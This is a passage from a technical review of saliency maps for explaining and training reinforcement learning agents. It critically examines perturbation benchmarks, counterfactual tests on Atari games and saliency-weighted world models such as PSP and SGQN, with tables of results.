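*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compared five perturbation methods on agents that played Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite. It didn't test gradients, but its results matter to anyone who wants to check a gradient map by masking objects.

They first repeated the scrambling test. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer, and replacing the blur with black spots did not really change this. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value fixed the problem, which probably arose because the original score adds up the squared changes in all the outputs. If blurring changes the last hidden layer by Δh, a random output layer turns this into WΔh, whose squared length is on average proportional to that of Δh, so the same regions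 stand out with random output weights. The column lengths of a Jacobian have this property too, so they show what moves the action in general rather than what favours a particular choice.

For their second test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that a map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the chosen action should recover quickly. They hid pixels by painting them black or replacing them with random values. They measured the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, which they estimated as that Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions. The table gives the average area under the recovery curve for Pac-Man, where higher is better. SARFA is a method that looks for effects specific to the chosen action.

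| How the map was made | Q-value, hidden by black | Q-value, hidden by noise | Advantage, hidden by black | Advantage, hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black spots | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurring | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blurring, all actions | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
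| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Maps made with black patches gave the best Q-value result when the test also hid the frame with black, but did worse than a random map when it used noise. Maps made with grey patches showed the reverse. Results vary widely between game states, with standard deviations often larger than the averages, but the same reversal appears for Q-values in Frostbite and Space Invaders. A map can do well partly because it was made with the same kind of damage as the test uses.

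It is hard to judge a gradient map's accuracy from one masking test. If blacking out a ghost changes the action, the agent may be responding to the missing ghost or to the black patch left in the maze. Filling the masked region in several ways helps, as does choosing replacements that could occur in the game.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues went further by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw a new, valid picture. They first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, 46 claims in all. All 46 were based on reading the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also included an explanation of what the agent was doing.

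Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental support. One agent seemed to have memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers added a pellet beside the route, and the agent carried on without collecting it. In Space Invaders, an agent kept shooting from the left after the researchers turned the formation of ships upside down. The third claim was that a Seaquest agent did not understand its oxygen supply, and further games showed that it mostly died of suffocation. Gradient maps were the basis for 21 of the 46 claims, and none of those had such support.

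Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, but nobody had specified what the agent would do differently if it had understood. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. Researchers can then change the objects and check whether the agent behaves as predicted.

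They tested three hypotheses of this kind, using agents trained with one algorithm on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They made gradient maps, blur maps and object-masking maps of the same altered states and averaged the saliency in a box around each object. For the gradient maps, this average is almost the same as an object score, so these experiments are especially relevant to object rankings.

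#### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the agent uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top, where it can destroy many bricks quickly. Saliency maps often highlight these tunnels, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at them.

If a highlighted tunnel in Breakout means that the agent responds to the tunnel itself, the tunnel should stay highlighted when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks and found that the tunnel's saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. They then moved the ball and paddle left as well, to test whether the tunnel's distance from them mattered. The original saliency pattern did not return, so the saliency depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

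This means a general ability to recognise tunnels can't explain the highlighting. The agent could still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually makes them.

#### The Amidar score

In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since a given score would tend to appear at the same point in every game.

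Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They repeated each version 50 times and followed the first 1,000 steps. The agent collected less reward in every version, usually because it died early, though the size of the drop varied. Yet the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the unaltered game.

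They also checked whether the saliency changed most when the reward changed most. For object-masking maps, the correlations between the two were weak:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero at intervals | 0.274 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | 0.000007 |
| Frozen | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but by its own figures only the correlation for the frozen score is insignificant. The p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats all 1,000 steps as independent. Successive moments in a game are not independent, so the p-values exaggerate the certainty. The size of the correlations is more informative, and even the largest of these accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Gradient maps did slightly better, with correlations between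 0.26 and 0.29 for random, frozen and falling scores. Correlations for blur maps were between −0.10 and −0.02.

The maps correctly highlighted the score as something the agent relied on, since changing the score changed how well the agent played. But similar saliency went with very different losses of reward, so the maps' intensity couldn't show which change would do the most harm or what the agent was using the score for.

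#### Distance to the enemies

The third hypothesis was that enemies were highlighted because the agent had learned to recognise nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or further away, and the correlations for the five enemies were all close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039.

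In the blur maps, closer enemies had higher saliency during ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Most of this relationship disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Nearby enemies may have tended to appear in parts of the maze that were highlighted for other reasons, which anyone watching only the original game could easily have mistaken for a response to distance.

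The experiment tested whether saliency follows distance, not whether the agent avoids nearby enemies. An agent could respond just as strongly to a distant enemy that is about to block its path, or it could avoid a nearby one through a mechanism that the saliency map measures poorly.

### What "exploratory, not explanatory" means

Atrey and colleagues advise treating saliency maps only as a source of hypotheses. By that standard, researchers shouldn't conclude, as they often do, that a highlighted object explains a clever move. Switching between gradient, blur and object-masking maps doesn't make this inference safe, because their examples include all three.

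These results don't show that the maps are random or that highlighted objects have no influence. The Amidar score is a counterexample. Three hypotheses about two games are also too few to show how often such explanations are wrong. Huber and colleagues add that when a hypothesis fails, it may be unclear whether the map was inaccurate or a person misread an accurate one. The tunnel could be an example of misreading, since an agent may be sensitive to a gap in one place and not in another.

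Part of the criticism does not apply to uses that need only a ranking of objects. A tunnel's pixels can be weighted without deciding whether the agent "aims" at the tunnel. But the weak correlations with reward are a problem for rankings too, because they suggest that the size of a score is a poor guide to how much harm a change would do.

### Findings that survived a test

Bojarski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, tested whether the regions highlighted by their maps affect a network that steers from camera images. They made the maps from the network's internal activations rather than its gradients. Shifting the highlighted regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting everything else had much less effect. This is direct evidence that the network relies on the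 highlighted regions, and the same test would work just as well for gradient maps.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps highlighted the timer and background scenery in the game Sonic. These change as the player advances, so an agent can use them to track its progress through familiar levels. The maps suggested that agents can overfit to irrelevant parts of the observation, and the team confirmed this with simpler tasks in which only those parts differed between levels.

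*Understanding RL Vision* used integrated gradients to find which hidden-layer features affected the CoinRun agent's value function, then edited the network to remove particular features. Removing the buzzsaw feature caused the large rise in buzzsaw deaths described earlier, but left deaths from other causes almost unchanged over 10,000 levels. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

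These effects are specific enough to show that the researchers had identified the features correctly, but they hadn't found everything the agent used. When they made the saws invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, compared with 12.76% for the edited agent. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the increase in losses that invisible saws caused, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

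The researchers also trained agents on fewer levels. With only 100, the features behind the value function focused on irrelevant background objects, and the agents completed 62% to 64% of new levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99%, and their features were much easier to interpret. Two researchers rated the features by eye and could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at, so the link between interpretable features and good generalisation is tentative.

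Even a map that correctly highlights the coin can give the wrong idea of what a CoinRun agent is trying to do. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. When later experiments moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. A test can show which one an agent is trying to reach only if the coin and the end of the level are in different places.

### Following saliency through training

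Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the saliency of objects throughout training and combined this with tests of behaviour. They mostly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's value backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it. They added up these values for each object and calculated its share of the total. Their main findings for video games also held when they used plain gradients, SmoothGrad or blurring.

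They used the same set of images throughout training, which removes some of the usual problems. A brick wall covers more pixels than a ball and has more edges, so its share of the gradient may be large for reasons unrelated to the agent. But if its share rises while the images stay the same, the network must have changed.

The team trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout. Saliency moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle early in training, before the agents' performance had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency was about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, but about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

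Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and score display had no measurable effect on any of them. This is the best evidence here that object-level saliency can predict which agents will fail. But the test compares only two algorithms with two others, and the two pairs also differ in how they learn, so it doesn't show that a 60% share would be a warning sign elsewhere.

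In a version of Pong with a second ball that had no effect on the reward, that ball still received some saliency. In 100 follow-up trials, an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more saliency, but they sometimes went for the useless one, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences. The saliency maps had correctly shown that the agents relied on a distractor.

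The last experiments used a simulated human arm that had to press one of several buttons. The agents could see the buttons and sense the position of their own joints. When the buttons stayed in the same place, the agents could largely rely on joint position. When the buttons moved during training, saliency on the buttons increased significantly, as one would expect if the agents now had to look for them. The agents trained with moving buttons performed much worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so high saliency on the right object did not mean they had mastered the task.

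### Do the maps help people?

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels. Without saliency maps, 11 students correctly said the control agent had the more robust strategy. After seeing the same videos with maps, 18 did. Twenty-one correctly identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information. The students always saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents twice.

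Recognising an obvious flaw is easier than predicting what an agent will do. In a Pac-Man study by Iyer and colleagues, object maps were no more useful than screenshots for predicting the next move. Iyer and colleagues suggest that maps might help more when an agent behaves in ways people would not expect from the screen, but testing this would require selecting such situations in advance.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a study in which four groups of participants saw either saliency maps, a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected, both, or neither. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it expected to die, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. If the groups were about the same size and the maps made no difference, ten or more of the fifteen would have seen maps about 15% of the time.

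The evidence for the reward breakdown was stronger. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the breakdown, as had all eight who noticed a bug in the agent. A saliency map can direct someone to the right part of the screen, but they still have to work out whether the agent treats what is there as a danger or an opportunity.

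## Does weighting a world model by object saliency help an agent ignore distractions?

Weighting a world model's errors requires only a ranking of the objects, not an explanation of how the policy uses them. In tests with an unusually difficult background, Hutson and colleagues' method, Policy-Shaped Prediction (PSP), scored more than twice as high as an ordinary world-model agent. But an agent with no world model scored even higher, and a part of PSP that doesn't use pixel gradients produced most of the gain by itself.

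### Why a world model learns useless detail

In DreamerV3, the agent that PSP modifies, the policy trains on image codes that the world model predicts. To train the policy, these codes only need to support good reward predictions. But Kim, Lanier and Fox (2025), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, point out that rewards alone give a network too little information to learn from. DreamerV3 therefore also trains a decoder to reconstruct each image from its code. For a 64 by 64 colour image, the decoder must predict 12,288 numbers at every step, compared with one number for the reward.

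The reconstruction error adds up over all the pixels, so whatever covers most of the image, usually the background, has the most influence on training.

Another part of the training penalises codes that the model could not have predicted from its memory and the last action. In *MInCo*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this penalty conflicts with redrawing the image when the background keeps changing. The decoder needs the new background in the code, but the penalty discourages the model from putting it there.

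This conflict should fade if the background is predictable. Once the model has learned the pattern, keeping the background in the code carries little penalty in training and improves the reconstructed image. Training then gives the model no reason to drop the background, however useless it is, and the background takes up capacity that the model needs for the agent's own body.

### Weighting errors by value

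Voelcker and colleagues had worked on the same problem for agents that receive a list of state variables, such as joint angles, instead of an image. An earlier approach measured a model's error by comparing the value of the predicted state with the value of the true next state, so if both were worth 10, the error was zero. Voelcker and colleagues found this unstable with neural networks, because many states can have the same value, including some that the agent has never visited, where the value function's output is only a guess. In their pendulum experiment, the model settled on predicting states that no real pendulum could reach, and it diverged as soon as the value function changed.

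Their alternative, Value-Gradient weighted Model loss (VaGraM), multiplies the squared error in each variable by the square of the value function's gradient for that variable, taken at the true next state. If the gradient is 2 for the height of a robot's torso and 0.01 for an irrelevant variable, an error in torso height adds 40,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the irrelevant variable. The loss is lowest at the true next state, so a distant state that happens to have the same value no longer minimizes it.

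VaGraM was tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. With a large model, an ordinary loss did just as well. When the network was shrunk from four layers of 200 units to two layers of 64, the model trained with the ordinary loss could no longer keep the hopper upright, while VaGraM performed almost as well as before.

They also added irrelevant variables that changed in complicated ways. With five of these, the two losses did about equally well, and with 15, VaGraM did much better. With 20, neither could reliably stabilise the hopper, because there was no longer enough data for the value function to learn which variables mattered. So the weights help when the model is short of capacity, as long as the value function that supplies them has already learned what matters.

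Images make this harder because a pixel can show a leg in one frame and the background in the next, whereas a state variable always means the same thing. VaGraM's value function also takes the state directly as input, while DreamerV3's policy takes codes produced by the world model. PSP's gradient therefore passes through the encoder it is meant to improve, so a poor encoder produces poor weights.

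### The training loop

PSP repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores its images, actions and rewards. The segmentation model SAM divides each image into regions when it arrives.
2. Training draws stored sequences of 64 steps. The encoder turns the images into codes, the policy computes its average actions, and a backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel.
3. PSP averages the absolute gradients within each region, rescales them and mixes in a small uniform weight.
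4. The decoder redraws the images, and PSP multiplies each pixel's squared error by its weight. The errors in predicting rewards and codes enter the loss as usual.
5. The optimiser updates the world model, and the policy and value function train on sequences that the updated model imagines.

Only the training of the world model differs from DreamerV3. The finished agent runs without SAM and without computing any pixel gradients.

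PSP also trains the encoder to leave out the agent's previous action, since DreamerV3 already feeds that action into its memory. Hutson and colleagues add a small network, the adversarial action head, that learns to predict the previous action from the encoder's output. They multiply the gradient of the head's error by 1,000 and subtract it from the encoder's update, so the encoder learns to make the prediction fail. The idea comes from animals, which use copies of their motor commands to cancel the sensations their own movements cause.

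This could remove useful information, because an image also shows consequences of the last action, such as a leg that has just moved. An encoder that hid the action completely would also hide some of that movement. The head doesn't seem to do much harm in practice, since adding it to plain DreamerV3 raised the average score on an ordinary background from 521 to 674.

### A background that depends on the action

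Hutson and colleagues designed the Reafferent benchmark to make predictable distractions as harmful as possible. The name comes from the biological term for sensations that an animal's own movement produces, such as the sight of its shadow moving.

The benchmark has 2,500 backgrounds, each a 16 by 16 grid of randomly coloured squares. The background depends on the time since the episode began, which has 625 possible values, and on which of four ranges contained the first component of the previous action. A model can predict the background perfectly, but only by memorising 640,000 coloured squares, none of which help the agent. The design also defeats methods that assume distractions are independent of the agent's actions.

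DreamerV3 drew the background accurately but blurred the cheetah or replaced it with background, especially in poses where the next movement was uncertain. As a control, Hutson and colleagues used the same backgrounds but picked one at random at every step. DreamerV3 then learned to run well, so the failure came from the background being predictable and not from the clutter itself.

They tested agents on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, making a simulated cheetah run and making a simulated hopper stand. Scores go up to 1,000. Among the baselines, DrQv2 has no world model and learns directly from images. The others are model-based: DreamerPro does not reconstruct images, while TIA and Denoised MDP are designed to separate relevant from irrelevant information. The table gives the average and standard deviation of three runs.

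| Background and task | DrQv2 | DreamerV3 | DreamerPro | TIA | Denoised MDP | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reafferent, Cheetah Run | 565 ± 36 | 158 ± 46 | 40 ± 9 | 200 ± 204 | 7 ± 4 | 383 ± 24 |
| Reafferent, Hopper Stand | 210 ± 354 | 5 ± 4 | 4 ± 1 | 1 ± 0 | 2 ± 3 | 129 ± 216 |
| Plain, Cheetah Run | 736 ± 17 | 521 ± 136 | 908 ± 2 | 774 ± 23 | 763 ± 63 | 712 ± 32 |
| Plain, Hopper Stand | 753 ± 207 | 867 ± 16 | 890 ± 11 | 298 ± 512 | 898 ± 14 | 866 ± 54 |
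| Driving video, Cheetah Run | 364 ± 61 | 244 ± 81 | 179 ± 24 | 549 ± 239 | 397 ± 112 | 409 ± 125 |
| Driving video, Hopper Stand | 781 ± 110 | 174 ± 161 | 562 ± 103 | 201 ± 172 | 13 ± 17 | 418 ± 119 |

On Cheetah Run with the Reafferent background, PSP scored nearly twice as much as TIA, the best of the other model-based agents, and its three runs were much more consistent. But DrQv2, which has no world model, scored higher still, and PSP closed only a little over half of the gap between DreamerV3 and DrQv2. DrQv2's encoder learns as part of the policy, so it never has to reconstruct the background. DrQv2 is the better choice if only the score on this task matters, but PSP is useful to someone who wants a world model for other reasons, such as learning from less experience.

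The Hopper result is much weaker. One PSP run scored 378 and the other two averaged about 4. None of the twelve runs of the other model-based agents succeeded, but if one of the fifteen runs had succeeded by luck, there was a 20% chance it would be one of PSP's three. Two other versions of PSP, with different segmentation models, each succeeded once in three runs, with scores of only 82 and 114. Including these, PSP succeeded in three of nine runs and the other agents in none of twelve. If the method made no difference, PSP would have had all three successes about 6% of the time.

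### Ordinary backgrounds

On plain backgrounds, PSP scored about the same as the best agents on Hopper Stand but well below DreamerPro on Cheetah Run. It did no worse than DreamerV3, so the weighting doesn't seem to hurt when there are no distractions.

The driving videos are distractions unrelated to the agent's actions. TIA had the highest average on Cheetah Run, and DrQv2 and DreamerPro both beat PSP on Hopper Stand. PSP's advantage was that it scored over 400 on both tasks, whereas the three model-based methods designed for distractions each did badly on at least one task.

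The paper gives two scores for PSP on Cheetah Run with the driving video. The main comparison lists 408.6 ± 125.1, while a comparison of segmentation models lists 364.4 ± 60.7 for what should be the same agent. The second figure matches DrQv2's in the main comparison, which suggests a copying error. PSP's small lead over DrQv2 on that task is therefore unreliable.

### Which part of PSP helps?

Hutson and colleagues removed parts of PSP and measured the effect on Cheetah Run, again with three runs of each version:

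| Gradient used for weights | Pooled by region | Adversarial head | Plain background | Reafferent background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | 521 ± 136 | 158 ± 46 |
| None | – | Yes | 674 ± 51 | 324 ± 2 |
| Policy | No | No | 418 ± 53 | 379 ± 47 |
| Policy | No | Yes | 742 ± 80 | 188 ± 9 |
| Policy | Yes | No | 654 ± 44 | 231 ± 59 |
| Policy | Yes | Yes | 712 ± 32 | 383 ± 24 |
| Value | No | No | 382 ± 65 | 446 ± 127 |

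The adversarial head alone raised the Reafferent score from 158 to 324, about three quarters of PSP's total gain over DreamerV3. The head does not use saliency. It trains the encoder to discard information about the previous action, which the Reafferent background roughly reveals, so it suits this benchmark particularly well.

Pooled gradients added another 59 points on top of the head. With only three runs of each version, Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05, without correcting for the number of versions compared. This is weak evidence that object saliency improves on the head alone.

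The parts also interact strangely. With the head, unpooled gradients lowered the Reafferent score from 324 to 188, and pooling them raised it to 383. Without the head, unpooled gradients raised the score from 158 to 379, and pooling them lowered it to 231. Both changes from pooling are large compared with the spread between runs.

The reason isn't clear. Perhaps the head's gradient, multiplied by 1,000, overwhelms a drawing error that depends mostly on a few noisy pixels, and pooling restores the balance. The signs of the gradients may also matter. If the unpooled versions used signed gradients, as the published formula does, pooling also removed the negative weights, so the comparison mixes two changes.

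The highest Reafferent score, 446, came from unpooled value gradients without the head. That version's scores varied the most between runs, and it scored lowest on the plain background. Unpooled policy gradients without the head also did worse on that background than plain DreamerV3. Hutson and colleagues attribute the low scores to the background being static, since nothing in training then keeps the gradient there small.

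This explanation fits the two poor scores, but not the rest of the table. With the head, unpooled policy gradients gave the best plain-background score, 742, although the background was just as static. The explanation also doesn't account for pooling raising the score from 418 to 654 without the head. Pooling may have helped by spreading the cheetah's weight over its whole body, so that the model learned to draw complete legs instead of a few scattered pixels. It can't have helped by moving weight from the background to the cheetah, because averaging absolute gradients within regions leaves the background's total weight unchanged.

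Only the full version of PSP did well on both backgrounds, which is a good practical reason to prefer it. But Hutson and colleagues ran these comparisons on a single task, and the strong interactions make it hard to predict which parts would help on other tasks.

### A poor policy and a poor model

If the world model closely follows the gradients of an untrained policy, it may fail to learn the parts of the scene that a better policy would need. The policy can't improve without those parts, so its gradients remain a poor guide to which parts matter.

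This can also happen to a single object. If the encoder leaves a ball out of the code, the ball in the current image can't affect the policy's action, so the gradient on the ball is zero. PSP then gives the ball little weight, so training does little to make the encoder include it. VaGraM doesn't have this problem, because its value function receives every state variable as input from the start.

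PSP's main protection is the uniform part of its weights, which makes the model learn to reconstruct even regions with no gradient. When Hutson and colleagues removed this part, scores rose more slowly early in training. The reward predictor can also lead the encoder to represent the ball, because it trains the encoder too and can use anything that helps predict reward, but this helps little if rewards are rare.

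If an agent's task changes, its world model may have neglected what the new task requires. Hutson and colleagues trained a simulated walker to run, then after a million steps rewarded it for standing instead. In a separate test, they changed the Reafferent distraction after a million steps. PSP adapted quickly in both tests, the first with three runs and the second with two.

These results are encouraging, but the change of task was mild. Running and standing both depend on the walker's body and the ground, which PSP would already have been reconstructing well. A harder test would switch to a task that depends on an object the agent had learned to ignore. If the kitchen arm trained to fetch the carrot had spent a million steps ignoring the orange, it might have to relearn how to represent the orange before it could fetch it.

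### Segmentation and cost

Hutson and colleagues also tried SAM2, a newer segmentation model that comes in several sizes. The smallest version doubled the speed of segmentation and gave nearly the same scores on Cheetah Run, whatever the background. But on Hopper Stand with the driving video, the score fell from 418 to 187. The large version raised it to 465, which supports their view that the small one had trouble separating the platform from the video. So the outlines need to be more accurate when the important objects are harder to see.

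PSP trains much more slowly than DreamerV3. The pixel gradient accounts for most of the difference:

| Version | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 19.0 | 53 ms |
| With adversarial head | 17.1 | 58 ms |
| With head and policy gradient | 5.9 | 169 ms |
| Full PSP | 5.0 | 200 ms |

About three quarters of the extra time is spent computing the gradient. Hutson and colleagues say that much of this is avoidable, because their program differentiates the policy with respect to all 64 steps of a sequence when it only needs the current step. The figures also understate the computation that segmentation requires, because SAM ran on four separate graphics cards while four others trained the agent. A run took about a day and a half on the eight cards, or 12 card-days. The other agents needed a single card and usually less than a day.

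### Choosing the relevant objects by hand

For many robot tasks, a person can list the objects that matter. Kim and colleagues use this knowledge in Segmentation Dreamer, which also modifies DreamerV3. The agent still receives the whole image, but the decoder has to reconstruct only the relevant objects, with everything else blanked out. The masks come from the simulator or from a segmentation model given one to ten labelled examples. This method replaces the policy's local sensitivity with human judgement about task relevance, so it works from the first training step, when a policy-to-pixel gradient would be close to random.

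Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, tested the method with driving videos in the background. With perfect masks, it matched on most tasks a DreamerV3 agent trained without distractions. It also learned to swing up a pole when rewards were sparse, which none of the other methods they tried could do. Sparse rewards are probably the hardest case for PSP as well, because a policy that has rarely received a reward has no useful gradients. The 2025 version of the paper adds a real robot that learned in simulation to follow a lane.

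Human judgement can also be wrong. On Cheetah Run, the agent with perfect masks did worse than DreamerV3 did without distractions. Kim and colleagues had marked only the cheetah as relevant, and they suspect that the model also needed the ground to predict how the feet would make contact. A gradient might have shown that the ground mattered, but only if the policy had already learned to use it.

A hard mask makes segmentation errors more serious. If the segmentation model misses a leg in one frame, the decoder learns to leave it out. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second decoder to predict the mask, because its predictions are less likely to miss a leg briefly. Where this decoder marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model doesn't, training ignores the drawing error at that pixel. With masks from a model that had seen one example, the change raised the Cheetah Run score from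 486 to 619 and the Walker Run score from 557 to 730, averaged over four runs.

### Letting the agent's actions decide

Other recent methods focus on what the agent can control. MInCo drops the decoder. It makes two randomly shifted copies of each image and trains the encoder to give them similar codes. It also trains a network to infer the action the agent took between two successive images, which encourages the encoder to keep information about what the agent can move.

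Sun and colleagues report that MInCo scored 736 on Cheetah Run with video backgrounds and 825 with a plain background. On Hopper Stand, it scored 854 with videos and 884 without. These scores are far above PSP's, but the experiments aren't comparable. On the two video tasks, the ordinary Dreamer agent scored 100 and 24 in Sun and colleagues' experiments, while DreamerV3 scored 244 and 174 in Hutson and colleagues' experiments.

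MInCo uses gradients only to check its training, and the check doesn't show which parts of an image matter. Sun and colleagues measured how often the gradients of two training losses, with respect to the encoder's weights, pointed in broadly the same direction. The gradients did so more than half the time in MInCo and less than half the time in four older methods.

*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) keeps the decoder but controls where it can influence the model's code. A small attention module selects regions of the image, and only those regions enter the part of the model that predicts the future. A separate stream handles the rest of the image, and the agent discards that stream when it imagines the future. StarWM therefore models the background separately, whereas PSP reduces the weight of background errors.

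StarWM trains its attention using the same action-guessing task as MInCo and a second signal favouring regions that look similar from one frame to the next. When the background frames came in random order, StarWM scored highest on five of six tasks. It did less well with continuous video backgrounds, which also look similar from frame to frame and so drew some of the attention.

It also missed relevant things that the agent doesn't move directly. On a task where an arm has to reach a fixed target, StarWM scored 690 with random frames but only 391 with continuous video. When Zhang and colleagues added reward prediction to the attention signals, the score with continuous video rose to 789. On a task where the agent has to swing a ball into a cup, the same change raised the score from about 100 to about 300 with both kinds of background. So identifying what matters requires some signal from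 the task as well as control. PSP gets that signal from the policy, which could become sensitive to the ball as soon as it learned to use the ball.

The Reafferent background would probably cause trouble for both methods, though neither *MInCo* nor *STARWM* tests this. The background reveals part of the previous action, so a network trained to guess that action could rely heavily on the background. Training would then encourage the encoder or the attention to keep the distraction. PSP's adversarial head instead penalises the encoder for revealing the action.

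*Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) isolates what the agent controls by predicting the next state for several possible actions and subtracting the average prediction from each. Suppose three actions would move the agent to positions 1, 2 and 3, while a passing car would be at position 7 whatever the agent did. After subtraction, the agent's values are −1, 0 and 1, and the car's are all 0. This removes the car without using a reward, decoder or pixel gradient.

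In a small grid world with up to 60 distracting cells, an agent that planned with a saliency-weighted model reached its goal 92% to 93% of the time when there were distractors, while an agent with a standard model fell to 57%. The method did not bring a similar improvement in control on the DeepMind tasks. Li and colleagues think this is because the model's predictions became too inaccurate over longer plans.

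The subtraction can't remove a distraction that depends on the action. If the car would be at 6, 7 or 8 depending on what the agent did, subtracting the average would leave −1, 0 and 1, just as it does for the agent. When Li and colleagues made their distracting cells move with the action, success fell to 55–57% for every model they tried. They cite the Reafferent benchmark as a published example of this weakness but don't test their method on it.

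None of these four methods uses pixel gradients to decide what the world model should learn, and the experiments described here do not compare any of them directly with PSP. The Segmentation Dreamer preprint came out shortly before PSP, and *MInCo*, *STARWM* and *Dueling World Models* leave PSP out of their comparisons. The most informative missing experiment would be to test Segmentation Dreamer on the Reafferent background. A mask that blanks out the background should remove this distraction almost completely, so the result would show how much an agent loses by having to discover the relevant objects from its own gradients.

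## Does training a policy on its own saliency make it more robust?

PSP uses saliency to train a world model, so the saliency map affects the policy only indirectly. Other methods use a saliency map directly to train the policy or the critic, and they make agents more robust to new backgrounds and clutter. But in the best-controlled comparison, about four fifths of the gain came from blending random pictures into the training images, which requires no saliency map.

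### Saliency-guided Q-networks

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduces SGQN, a method built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. SGQN differentiates the critic's Q-value, not the actor's choice of action.

SGQN computes the map with guided backpropagation and turns it into a mask M. The mask is 1 for the highest-scoring 5% of pixel values (2% for small agents) and 0 for the rest. A consistency loss then compares the critic's estimates for the full and masked images:

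L = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

Here s is the image, a is the action and ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. If the critic outputs 10 for the full image and 7 for the masked one, the loss is 9. Training reduces this loss along with the critic's usual error, which makes the critic depend less on the pixels outside the mask.

SGQN also has an auxiliary task in which it blends the image with a random photograph, and a small decoder has to predict the original image's mask from the encoder's output. The encoder's output therefore has to include information about where the important regions are, even when the scenery changes.

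Bertoin and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps in front of a fixed background, then tested them with videos behind the agent. The "video hard" test also replaces the ground and the shadows. SGQN averaged 748 on this test over five simulated tasks, while the next best method, SVEA, averaged 468. SVEA trains the critic on both clean and blended images. The team also tested the two parts of SGQN separately:

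| Version | Training background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

If the two gains on the hard videos added up, the full method would score 611. Bertoin and colleagues explain the improvement beyond that as a "virtuous circle" in which the consistency loss sharpens the maps, sharper maps are better targets for the auxiliary task, and the resulting features improve the critic. They also combined SVEA with SODA, an older method with a similar auxiliary task, and the combination averaged only 401. So the gain doesn't come just from adding two losses of this general kind.

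An independent test in *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller lead for SGQN over SVEA. The test repeated each action for four steps on every task. With that setting, Bertoin and colleagues had measured 688 for SGQN and 437 for SVEA, a lead of about 250 points. On what appear to be the same five tasks, the *MaDi* scores average 611 and 461, a lead of about 150. Part of the drop comes from the Walker Stand task, where SGQN averaged only 694 even on the training background and varied widely between runs, so some runs probably never learned the task. With the easier videos, SVEA did better than SGQN across the six tasks in the new test (845 against 778).

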